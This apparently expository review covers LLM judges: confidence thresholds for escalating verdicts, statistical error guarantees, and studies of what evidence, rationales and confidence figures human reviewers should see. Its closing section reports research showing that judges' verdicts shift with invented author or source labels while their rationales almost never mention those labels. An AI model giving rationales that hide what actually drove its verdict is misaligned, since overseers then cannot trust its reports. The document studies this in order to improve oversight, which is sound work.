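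A model may also fail to act on the confidence it states. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models either answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. Answering is worthwhile on average only if the probability of being right is at least

λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 90% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models kept answering almost everything even at the highest penalties, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence made almost no difference.

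When the researchers themselves applied this rule to the models' stated confidence, the losses shrank. On a very difficult exam with high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a rescaled measure. That is still worse than the zero it would have earned by never answering, so its high confidence figures must have been overstated. These models were answering questions, not judging outputs, but a judge told to "escalate if unsure" may behave the same way. It is probably safer to have the judge report its confidence and let software compare it with a threshold.

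Asking a judge to rate effort instead of confidence may also help. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' ratings of how much effort a task required predicted their success with lower calibration error than their confidence ratings did. This result also comes from models doing tasks, not judging them.

### JEV: accept or escalate

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests routing by confidence in more detail. JEV is a commercial service from TypeSafe. It takes instructions, the material to judge and a list of allowed labels, and returns a probability for each label without writing any text. Its confidence, q, is the largest of these probabilities.

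The order of two answers can affect JEV's verdict, so the researchers run JEV with both orders and average the results. Suppose it gives answer A 95% when A comes first and 75% when A comes second. The average, q, is 85%. If the threshold is 90%, the software escalates the pair to GPT-6, which judges it without seeing JEV's verdict and makes the final decision.

The system therefore escalates items to a stronger LLM judge, not to a person. JEV returns no rationale, and neither does GPT-6, because the researchers had it answer in the same format. If an escalated item reached a human reviewer, the flag report would contain a verdict and a probability but no concern, marked passage or evidence. The researchers did not test a final human review.

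They compared the two judges on 1,850 pairs of answers and 3,000 answers that the judges checked against supplied evidence.

| JEV's confidence | Items | JEV's accuracy | GPT-6's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 3,744 | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Below 90% | 1,106 | 67.7% | 75.0% |

Where JEV's confidence is at least 90%, using GPT-6 instead would bring no improvement on average. JEV costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12, so escalating only the items below 90% saves a lot of money. These items also include 92 of the 95 pairs where reversing the order changed JEV's verdict, based on its confidence in the original order.

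Despite the near tie, JEV was wrong on about 198 of the 3,744 confident items according to the benchmarks' labels, and the system would accept all of these verdicts without further review. But some of the labels are mistaken. All but 27 of the 198 errors come from the evidence-checking benchmark. A team member rechecked 26 of that benchmark's items on which both JEV and GPT-6 had seemed wrong, and found that the evidence did not support the label in 24.

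The researchers fixed a threshold of 90% in advance and simulated the system on 1,610 new pairs. It escalated 31.5% of them, including 85% of those JEV got wrong. The final verdicts were right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. Most of these pairs were fairly easy. On the JudgeBench pairs, the system escalated 65% and saved only a third of the cost.

Rao and Callison-Burch found an even smaller gain in accuracy. They used low-priced LLM judges as the second stage and tried many thresholds. Even when they used the right answers to choose each threshold, the combination was never more than 2.7 points better than the best single judge. Using stronger models from the same companies made little difference. Escalating to another LLM can't correct an error that both judges make, so the main benefit is lower cost.

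### Choosing JEV's threshold from local examples

The right threshold depends on the task, so *JEV-as-a-Judge* recommends setting it with about 100 labeled items from the team's own work. For each item, the researchers record whether the combined system does better than GPT-6 alone (+1), worse (−1) or the same (0). They then look for the lowest threshold at which

average difference − 1.645 × standard deviation / √n ≥ −0.02

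where n is the number of items. The second term allows for luck in a small sample. For example, if the system gets 2 of 100 items wrong that GPT-6 gets right, and there are no other differences, the average is −2 points. That would seem just acceptable, but the formula gives −4.3 points, so the team should use a stricter threshold.

When the researchers repeatedly drew small samples from their data, thresholds chosen by the average alone lost more than two points on the remaining items in 40% to 50% of draws. Adding this allowance reduced that to about 5% of draws.

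They also tested the rule live on 570 pairs from two new sets, where JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The rule set the thresholds at 95% and 99%. The system escalated 74% of the pairs and matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

### Tasks where confident judges are guessing

A confidence threshold can't separate a judge's right answers from its wrong ones if the judge is equally confident in both. The researchers had three judges look for false statements in 200 general chatbot responses, with no source to check them against. JEV agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time, GPT-4.1 mini 54.0% and GPT-5.4 56.0%, which is close to chance. Yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%, and JEV's AUROC was 0.498. On summaries that came with the original document, the same judges agreed with about 69% of the labels. The texts and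 labels also differed, so the missing source may not explain the whole gap.

This is a reason for the online shop not to rely on a judge's confidence about refund deadlines unless the prompt includes the returns policy. Without the policy, a judge might accept "within 60 days" with 95% confidence because the sentence looks normal.

Style can mislead JEV as well. When the worse of two answers was written more elaborately, JEV chose correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for GPT-6. Its confidence was also less informative on these pairs. Among pairs it judged with 90% to 95% confidence, JEV was wrong on 26 of 151 when the worse answer was more elaborate and on 7 of 136 when the two answers had the same style. A confidence threshold that a team sets using plainly written answers may therefore be too low for a chatbot that writes long, polished ones.

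### Trust or Escalate: guaranteeing an error rate

*Trust or Escalate* gives a statistical guarantee about the verdicts that a team accepts. The team chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and a tolerated chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The method then looks for a threshold λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here "people" means the majority of human annotators, and each verdict is a choice between two answers. The procedure has four steps.

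1. Collect human judgments on a calibration set. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 items.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count how many verdicts it accepts and how many of those disagree with people.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, using the binomial distribution. This is the highest rate that would still produce so few disagreements at least a fraction δ of the time.
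4. If the bound is no higher than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and use the last threshold that passed.

Ten items are too few to guarantee a low error rate. At a threshold of 94%, the shop's judge has four accepted verdicts and no errors, but with δ = 10% the upper bound on its error rate is still 44%. To guarantee an error rate of at most 15%, the shop would need at least 15 accepted verdicts with no errors.

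In the main test, on summaries, the researchers aimed for 90% agreement and set δ to 10%. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test items.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| Accept GPT-4's verdict if its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Use the lowest threshold for GPT-4 that met the target on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
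| *Trust or Escalate*, with two cheaper judges before GPT-4 | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The guarantee held as often as it should, but the judges gave no verdict on 44% of the summaries. Human reviewers would have to decide those, and would probably find them hard too. In another dataset, human annotators agreed less often on the items the judges gave no verdict on (81.5%) than on those they judged (90.2%).

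The guarantee assumes that the calibration items are independent random samples from the same population as the future ones. If the shop expands to a country with different consumer law, it needs new calibration items. Jung and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, with slightly lower coverage. A change of subject could be harder to handle. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier research on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another.

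The method also relies on errors becoming more common as the threshold falls, which doesn't hold in the ten-item example. Even without the upper bound, a search for 85% accuracy that starts at the highest threshold would stop when it reached the error at 93% and settle on a threshold of 94%. It would never reach a threshold of 80%, which meets the target with much higher coverage.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the average error rate across accepted verdicts. A judge with an error rate below 10% could still be wrong about every refund deadline if few answers mentioned one.

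### Localize-Then-Decide: a shortlist first

A judge's confidence is less closely linked to its accuracy when it has many candidates to choose from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, point out that a judge choosing among 20 responses has to divide its probability among all of them, so even the best one may get a low probability. They measured how often raising the confidence threshold lowered agreement with people, where 0 means never and about 0.5 means that the order is random. For one judge choosing the best summary, this measure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20.

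Their method therefore has two stages. The first produces a shortlist by conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. For each of n calibration items, the researchers record the rank the judge gave to the response that people preferred. They sort these ranks from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 items and α = 10%, that is the 90th. If that rank is 3, the judge keeps its top three responses for every new item, and the shortlist will contain the human choice at least 90% of the time.

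In the second stage, the system measures how far the judge's favorite is ahead of the runner-up on the shortlist. If the lead is large enough, the system accepts the favorite. Otherwise it abstains or escalates. The researchers set the required lead in nearly the same way as Jung and colleagues set their threshold, with a tolerated error rate of ε when the human choice is on the shortlist. The accepted verdicts should then agree with people at least

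(1 − ε) × (1 − α)

of the time. With both error rates at 10%, this is 81%. To reach 90% overall, a team would need to set both at about 5%.

As in *Trust or Escalate*, the calibration items must resemble future items. The method also assumes that people prefer exactly one response, and that the shortlist doesn't miss this response more often when the favorite has a larger lead. The researchers support the last assumption with data but can't prove it in general. They report that, compared with a single threshold, the method meets its targets more often and accepts substantially more items.

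A judge reviewing a single chatbot answer has no rival answers to shortlist, but it could shortlist the quality dimensions that may be at fault. If it was too uncertain to name one, a reviewer could start with a shortlist such as "accuracy or completeness". The researchers did not test this use, and they assume that only one choice is correct, which would be false for an answer with two faults.

### Confidence for each quality dimension

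Like an overall score, an overall confidence figure doesn't show a reviewer where to look. Suppose the shop's judge gives the following confidence in its verdicts on two answers.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Tone | All three verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 95% | 55% | 92% | 48% |
| Second answer | 55% | 95% | 92% | 48% |

The last column is the product of the three figures, which assumes that the judge's errors on the dimensions are independent. Both answers have an overall confidence of 48%. The reviewer should check whether the first answer is missing something and look up the facts in the second. With only the overall figure, they would have to do both checks on each answer.

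Comparing judges' ratings on each dimension can show where verdicts are least stable. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used five judges to rate customer support systems on five dimensions and derived a single pass or fail from the ratings. The judges differed most on how efficiently a system resolved the problem and how closely it followed the required workflow. But one judge gave higher average scores than the others on every dimension, so some of the disagreement reflects leniency rather than doubt about a particular output.

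Rao and Callison-Burch tested JEV and Decider, a similar model from the company Perplexity. Both judges can return a separate probability for each criterion in a single request. On six of seven collections with graded criteria, JEV's confidence had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.70 and Decider's between 0.60 and 0.78, so confidence helped somewhat in identifying wrong ratings. On the seventh, which consisted of essays by language learners, both were close to 0.5, the level of chance. Reporting a separate confidence for each dimension of these essays would give reviewers almost no help in finding the wrong ratings, even though the figures would look precise.

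A team can also train models to predict whether a judge's score will be close to a human expert's. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one for every combination of judge, task and dimension. The dimensions were groundedness (whether the source supports the text), relevance and completeness. The models use features of the text such as length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system selects the judges predicted to be most reliable and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones.

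The combined scores matched the experts' rankings better than the scores from any single judge or a fixed panel. The researchers used the predictions to choose judges, but a flag report could also show the predictions to the reviewer as confidence in each dimension. A separate test would be needed to find out whether these figures help reviewers make better decisions.

Separate figures also require more labeled data, because a judge that is well calibrated on tone may be overconfident on accuracy. To guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with δ = 10%, a team needs at least 45 accepted verdicts with no errors. To guarantee this on three dimensions, it needs at least 45 for each, and considerably more if the judge makes any mistakes.

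## Evidence or verdicts: Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

The JEV system passes uncertain items to a stronger LLM judge, but Google DeepMind sent such items to people and tested what to show them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compared ten displays, ranging from no help to the judge's full report. In the main experiment, people did best when they saw quotations from web pages without the judge's verdict. In a later round with people who had more practice, the quotations made no significant difference.

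### How the judge checks a sentence

The task was to decide whether one sentence from a chatbot's answer was accurate. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, referring to phosphorus and nitrogen in an answer about green lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct.

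The judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It works in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web until it has enough material on each claim.
3. It selects quotations as evidence, which software compares with the search results word for word.
4. It writes a rationale for each claim, citing the quotations.
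5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the judge 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the judge's verdict and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the confidence would be 61%. With only two possible verdicts, the confidence can't fall below 50%. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

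### Sending one sentence in seven to people

In the first round, 475 crowdworkers checked the sentences without the judge's help, with five or six people rating each one. Individual crowdworkers were right 75.1% of the time and the judge 87.7% of the time, but people did better than the judge on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. The researchers therefore accepted the judge's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the crowdworkers' majority verdict.

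| Judge's confidence | Sentences | Judge right | Crowdworkers' majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92%) | not used |
| 0.62 or less | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) |

The improvement depends on how many sentences go to people and how much better they are on those sentences:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − judge's accuracy)

Here 280 of 1,918 sentences, or 14.6%, went to people, so overall accuracy rose by 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points. The increase from 87.7% to 89.3% amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts.

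With one reviewer per sentence, the gain would shrink to about one point, because individuals without help were right on only 67.3% of the 280 sentences in the second round. The system also left about 125 of the judge's errors in place because the judge's confidence was above the threshold. And the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

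### What the ten displays contained

For the second round, the researchers divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72 people. Each group saw one display and rated sentences whose confidence was 0.75 or lower, but the main results cover only the 280 sentences at 0.62 or lower. All the crowdworkers could also search the web.

In the paper's example of a full report, the question is whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. According to one quotation in the evidence, strawberries contain 58.8 mg per 100 g, and according to another, an adult needs 40 mg a day. The rationale compares the two numbers, the verdict is "Accurate", and the confidence is "high (95%)". The ten displays contained different parts of such a report.

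| Display | Search results | Quoted evidence | Rationale | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | – | – | – | – |
| Search results | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Evidence | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| Rationale | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| Rationale and confidence | yes | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Rationale and verdict | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Full report | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
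| Verdict | – | – | – | yes | – |
| Verdict and confidence | – | – | – | yes | yes |
| Debate | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |

The debate display showed two reports side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Every display except "no help" included a warning that the information could be misleading.

### When the judge was right and when it was wrong

Jain and colleagues split the results by whether the judge's verdict was correct, even for displays that did not show the verdict.

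| Display | Accuracy when the judge was right | Accuracy when the judge was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Rationale and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 71.3% in this table is the accuracy of individuals on the sentences the judge got right. It matches the earlier majority-vote figure for all 280 sentences only by coincidence. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the judge's accuracy of 60.5%: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 = 45.

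With the evidence display, people did significantly better when the judge was right and no worse when it was wrong. With the rationale and verdict, they gained nearly 15 points when the judge was right but lost about 16 when it was wrong. These losses offset most of the gain in the overall average.

Which display is better depends on how often the judge is right about the items people see. If people reacted to other items as they did to these, they would be more accurate with the rationale and verdict than with the evidence display once the judge was right on more than about 74% of the items. But there would be little reason to ask people about such items. If the judge were right on 90% of them, people who saw its rationale and verdict would be right on about 82%, fewer than the judge alone. Showing people the judge's conclusions helps least on uncertain items, which are the ones a routing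 system is most likely to send them.

Only the evidence display had significantly higher overall accuracy than no help (p = 0.023). This is modest support, because the researchers tested nine displays against no help, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. Accuracy was also higher with the evidence display (73.3%) than with the rationale and verdict (69.8%), but that difference was not significant.

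It is also unclear which part of the report caused the harm. Accuracy on the judge's errors fell significantly when the display showed the rationale and verdict, the full report, or the verdict and confidence. It fell, but not significantly, with the verdict alone and with the two displays that gave a rationale but no verdict. The largest of these three falls was almost the same size as the one for verdict and confidence, so the results don't show that hiding the verdict makes a rationale safe. A rationale that explains why each claim is true largely reveals the verdict.

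Search results alone and the debate display neither helped people when the judge was right nor harmed them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored these displays. The debate display contained twice as much text as the next longest, and people's overall accuracy with it, 64.9%, was the lowest of the ten.

The test of the evidence display was also easier than the display's name suggests, because the judge may have reached some wrong verdicts by misreading good sources. To find out how people respond to misleading evidence, the researchers would have had to classify the quotations separately from the verdicts.

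### Practice and the 91.3% result

Jain and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people rated the low-confidence sentences with the evidence display, compared with 89.3% for people without help. But the two figures come from different rounds, and people in the later round could have had practice.

The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a reliable majority vote, so the researchers ran an extra round with only the evidence display, open to everyone who had taken part before. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unassisted majority in the first round. That is about 37 more correct verdicts, or two percentage points on the full set.

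A final round allows a fairer comparison. It used the same pool of crowdworkers, who had more fact-checking experience by then, and some of them worked without help.

| Individual accuracy on the 280 sentences | No help | Evidence | Full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second round | 67.3% | 73.3% | no significant difference from no help |
| Extra round | not tested | 75.1% | not tested |
| Final round | 74.1% | no significant difference from no help | 70.0% |

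Practiced people without help were right 74.1% of the time, only one point below the 75.1% human accuracy underlying the 91.3% result. Much of the two-point improvement over the first round may therefore be due to practice. The unassisted people in the final round may have had more experience than those in the extra round, so this comparison doesn't prove that the evidence contributed nothing. But within the final round, where both groups worked under the same conditions, combining the judge with people gave 90.3% accuracy when the people had no help and 90.5% when they had evidence, a difference of about four sentences.

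The full report significantly lowered individual accuracy in the final round, from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice had improved people's own judgment, so following a judge that was right on only 60.5% of these sentences reduced their accuracy more. The group may also have changed in other ways, for example if less capable people had dropped out.

A team that tests a display on new reviewers therefore can't assume that the result will hold six months later. The judge will change too. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now an old model, and people may outperform a stronger judge on fewer sentences.

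### Why evidence can help: the cost of checking

Fok and Weld (2023) offer an influential explanation for such results in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. An explanation of how the AI reached its answer may be faithful and still be useless for verifying it.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose an AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. A person who sees only "yes" has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than searching for a path. This check can confirm the AI's answer but can't refute it, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

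Text can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, a reader can verify the answer by reading the highlight. But an AI might label a film review as positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, even though the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld describe such an explanation as plausible but wrong, because the highlighted words don't reveal the mistake.

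By this argument, evidence should help most with factual accuracy. A reviewer can confirm the shop's refund deadline from a quoted policy, but no quotation could settle whether the chatbot's tone is too cold. As with the maze, finding no contradiction in one quoted clause doesn't prove the answer is correct.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from earlier studies, showing whether people and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, it also did better when people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were known, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they classify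 written reasons for answers about long texts as verifiable in a study where people could question the AI, but not in another where they couldn't.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a related idea with mazes and a simulated AI. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against its benefits. In a simplified form, a person will check if

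q × L > C

where q is the chance that the AI is wrong, L the cost of accepting a wrong answer and C the cost of checking. Suppose the shop's reviewer believes that one flag in ten is wrong, and that accepting a wrong flag costs 20 minutes of corrections later. A check is then worth two minutes on average. If finding the policy takes three minutes, the reviewer will accept the flag unchecked. If the flag report quotes the relevant clause, reading it takes ten seconds and is worth the effort.

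The results of five studies with 731 people fitted this account. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to check and higher payments for correct answers each reduced it further.

The DeepMind results don't fit as well. The rationale-and-verdict display contained the same quotations as the evidence display, so checking was just as possible, yet people relied on the judge too much. Making checking easy therefore isn't enough if the display also gives a verdict. People had to read the quotations to reach a verdict when they saw only the evidence, but they could skip them when the judge's verdict was on the screen.

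Payment also had a different effect than it did in the maze task. Jain and colleagues repeated three of their conditions, offering a bonus equal to the hourly rate to people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the judge got wrong, the accuracy of people without help rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but people who saw the rationale and verdict still did significantly worse. The people who saw both also took longer than the groups not offered a bonus, which suggests that they were trying. Extra effort reliably exposes a bad path in a maze, but someone can read a well-written rationale carefully and still find it convincing.

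Fok and Weld also question the usual definition of over-reliance, which depends on whether the AI turns out to be wrong. Someone who is right 60% of the time would be sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even when it errs. They prefer to judge reliance by whether the person followed whichever of the two was more likely to be right. On DeepMind's 280 sentences, deferring to the judge was over-reliance under both definitions, because it led to errors and the judge was right less often than people working alone.

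### Evidence did not make reviews faster

Every form of help in the second round increased the average time per sentence. People took longest with search results alone, probably because these contained the most text, and they also took much longer with the evidence display than with no help. The study therefore does not support showing evidence as a way to save time on each item. The labor saving comes from routing, which leaves people 280 sentences to review instead of 1,918.

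The longer times are consistent with the argument about the effort of checking. If a quotation makes a check easy enough to be worthwhile, people may read it and follow the link where they would otherwise have guessed, and so spend more time in total even though each check takes less effort.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, found the opposite effect on time. Their 162 participants checked facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an LLM's explanation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The average share of wrong answers that each group caught follows from its accuracy and how often it accepted answers:

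share caught = (0.3 + accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct decision | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The paragraphs probably saved time here because people in that group read them instead of the full article, which they couldn't open. In DeepMind's experiments, people got the quotations in addition to a web search, which they could keep short. A flag report is more likely to save time if the reviewer would otherwise have to search a long document, such as the shop's returns policy.

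People with explanations missed far more errors but accepted nearly all the correct answers, so the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People with paragraphs rejected too many correct answers, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm them. A team that measured only accuracy and speed could easily choose the explanations and let most errors through.

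The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of an honest judge's explanation. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had prompted that AI to justify the answer. Although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer, it was more like an advocate than a judge. The paragraphs also had limits. For answers that summarized several parts of an article, people with the full text had the highest average accuracy, though their lead over people with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

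### When explanations did not increase over-reliance

Another experiment found no such harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as it takes to build. Everyone saw the verdict and a certainty figure, and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third saw no reasons. Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research.

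| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Used it when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when evidence is easy to reach. Their study doesn't contradict DeepMind's comparison of evidence with verdicts, because it tested the effect of adding explanations to verdicts that every group saw.

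Participants could also choose "do more research" instead of accepting the verdict, which was an easy way to avoid a mistake without finding the right answer. DeepMind's raters normally had to commit to an answer. The researchers had originally asked participants whether each claim was true or false, but people in early trials concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. Offering reviewers the "do more research" option may reduce over-reliance, but it creates extra work because someone then has to do the research.

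The explanations did make people open less evidence. That could save time if the explanation summarizes the evidence well, but it also gives people less chance to notice a bad summary. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking LLM answers about food science, raises a related concern about evidence itself. It cites an experiment in which even experts over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams. The tool therefore has users inspect and repair the diagrammed evidence instead of only viewing it beside the answer.

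An older experiment had results closer to DeepMind's. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims with search results or an LLM's explanations. People relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. Giving reasons both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but did not work significantly better than search results. In DeepMind's study, too, the debate display avoided over-reliance without making people more accurate.

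Explanations may add little once people have seen a verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many people probably relied on it too little, and the explanations did not correct that.

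### What a displayed confidence figure does

Low confidence figures did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading DeepMind's raters. The judge's confidence was between 50% and 62% for all 280 sentences, and the display described even 65% as "low". When the judge was wrong, people who saw the full report, which included the confidence figure, still did significantly worse than people without help. When it was right, their accuracy was 84%, compared with 86% for people who saw the rationale and verdict without the confidence figure.

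The figure is less useful when a system sends people only the items below a threshold, because all the figures they see then lie in a narrow range. Those figures give people reason to be careful with every item, but do little to help them decide which verdicts to reject.

People do respond to larger differences in certainty. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, they used the AI's verdict 62.6% of the time when its certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. But the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. People were therefore relying on a figure that couldn't help them tell which verdicts were right. Some of the difference in use may come from the particular claims, since there were only about two for each combination of certainty and correctness.

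*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews research in which showing people an AI's confidence helped them match their trust to its reliability but was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. In the paper's own experiment, people made better decisions when a calibrated model's confidence figures were adjusted using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks and probabilities. A judge's confidence may therefore need to be accurate and presented in a way that accounts for how people interpret probabilities.

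In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the confidence an AI displayed did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

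## Whether the stated reasons are the real reasons

A quoted source lets a reviewer check whether a judge's concern is correct, but not whether that concern led to the verdict. A judge might reject the shop's refund answer because a chatbot wrote it, then look for a fault and find that the answer gives the wrong deadline. If the judge then cited the deadline, its rationale would be correct about the error but unfaithful, because the error wasn't why it rejected the answer.

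### How to test a rationale

To test a rationale for faithfulness, researchers change one detail, called a cue, that should not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes, they check whether the rationale mentions the cue.

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The prompt says that an expert wrote answer A and an LLM wrote answer B. The researchers then swap the authorship labels and keep everything else the same, including the order of the answers.

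| Labels | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| A by an expert, B by an LLM | A is better | A explains the scattering of light more clearly |
| A by an LLM, B by an expert | B is better | B explains the scattering of light more clearly |

The answers are the same in both rows, so unless the verdict changed by chance, the labels changed it. If the judge had chosen A both times, the labels would not have been decisive for this pair. Neither rationale mentions the labels. If the judge had written that it trusted the expert, a reviewer could at least have objected.

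Passing the test doesn't prove a rationale is faithful, because the judge may respond to something the researchers didn't vary, such as length. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a broader test that estimates which concepts in a question most affect a model's answer, then compares them with the concepts in the model's explanation.

### Labels that the rationales leave out

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the label test on six LLM judges. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing collection. For each pair, they picked the better text and gave a brief reason. The researchers added invented labels about the text's source or date, or about its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education.

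They measured the effect of a pair of labels, such as "human" and "LLM", as

shift = % of pairs where the judge picks text 1 labeled "human" − % where it picks text 1 labeled "LLM"

with the other label on text 2 each time. If a judge picks the first story in 58 of 100 pairs when it has the human label and in 42 after the swap, the shift is 16 points. The paper also describes this measure as the share of verdicts that change, but that share can be larger. If 20 verdicts move toward the human label and 4 toward the LLM label, 24 verdicts change while the shift is still 16 points.

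The acknowledgment rate is the share of all rationales that mention the label. A judge that always disclosed a decisive label would have an acknowledgment rate at least as high as its shift, apart from random variation. For the stories, every judge's acknowledgment rate was well below its shift.

| Judge (stories) | Human over LLM: shift / mentioned | 2025 over 1950: shift / mentioned | Educated over uneducated: shift / mentioned |
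|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0% | 16 / 0% | 8 / 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 / 0% | 9 / 1% | 19 / 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 / 1.5% | 31 / 0% | 35 / 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 / 0% | 29 / 5% | 74 / 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 / 0% | 71 / 0% | 65 / 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 / 0% | 14 / 0% | 46 / 5.5% |

Source labels had less effect on the factual answers. For GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama, the shift toward "human" was 6 or 7 points. Each of these shifts is weak evidence on its own, because gender labels also produced shifts of up to 6 points, in no consistent direction.

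Marioriyad and colleagues report that judges prefer experts to other humans, humans to LLMs, and LLMs to unknown sources. They base the expert's top rank on GPT-4o's verdicts on the factual answers, where "expert" gained 18 points over "unknown" and "human" gained 7. They give no figure for a direct comparison of "expert" with "LLM". No judge mentioned the source label in more than 2% of its rationales, whichever label was used.

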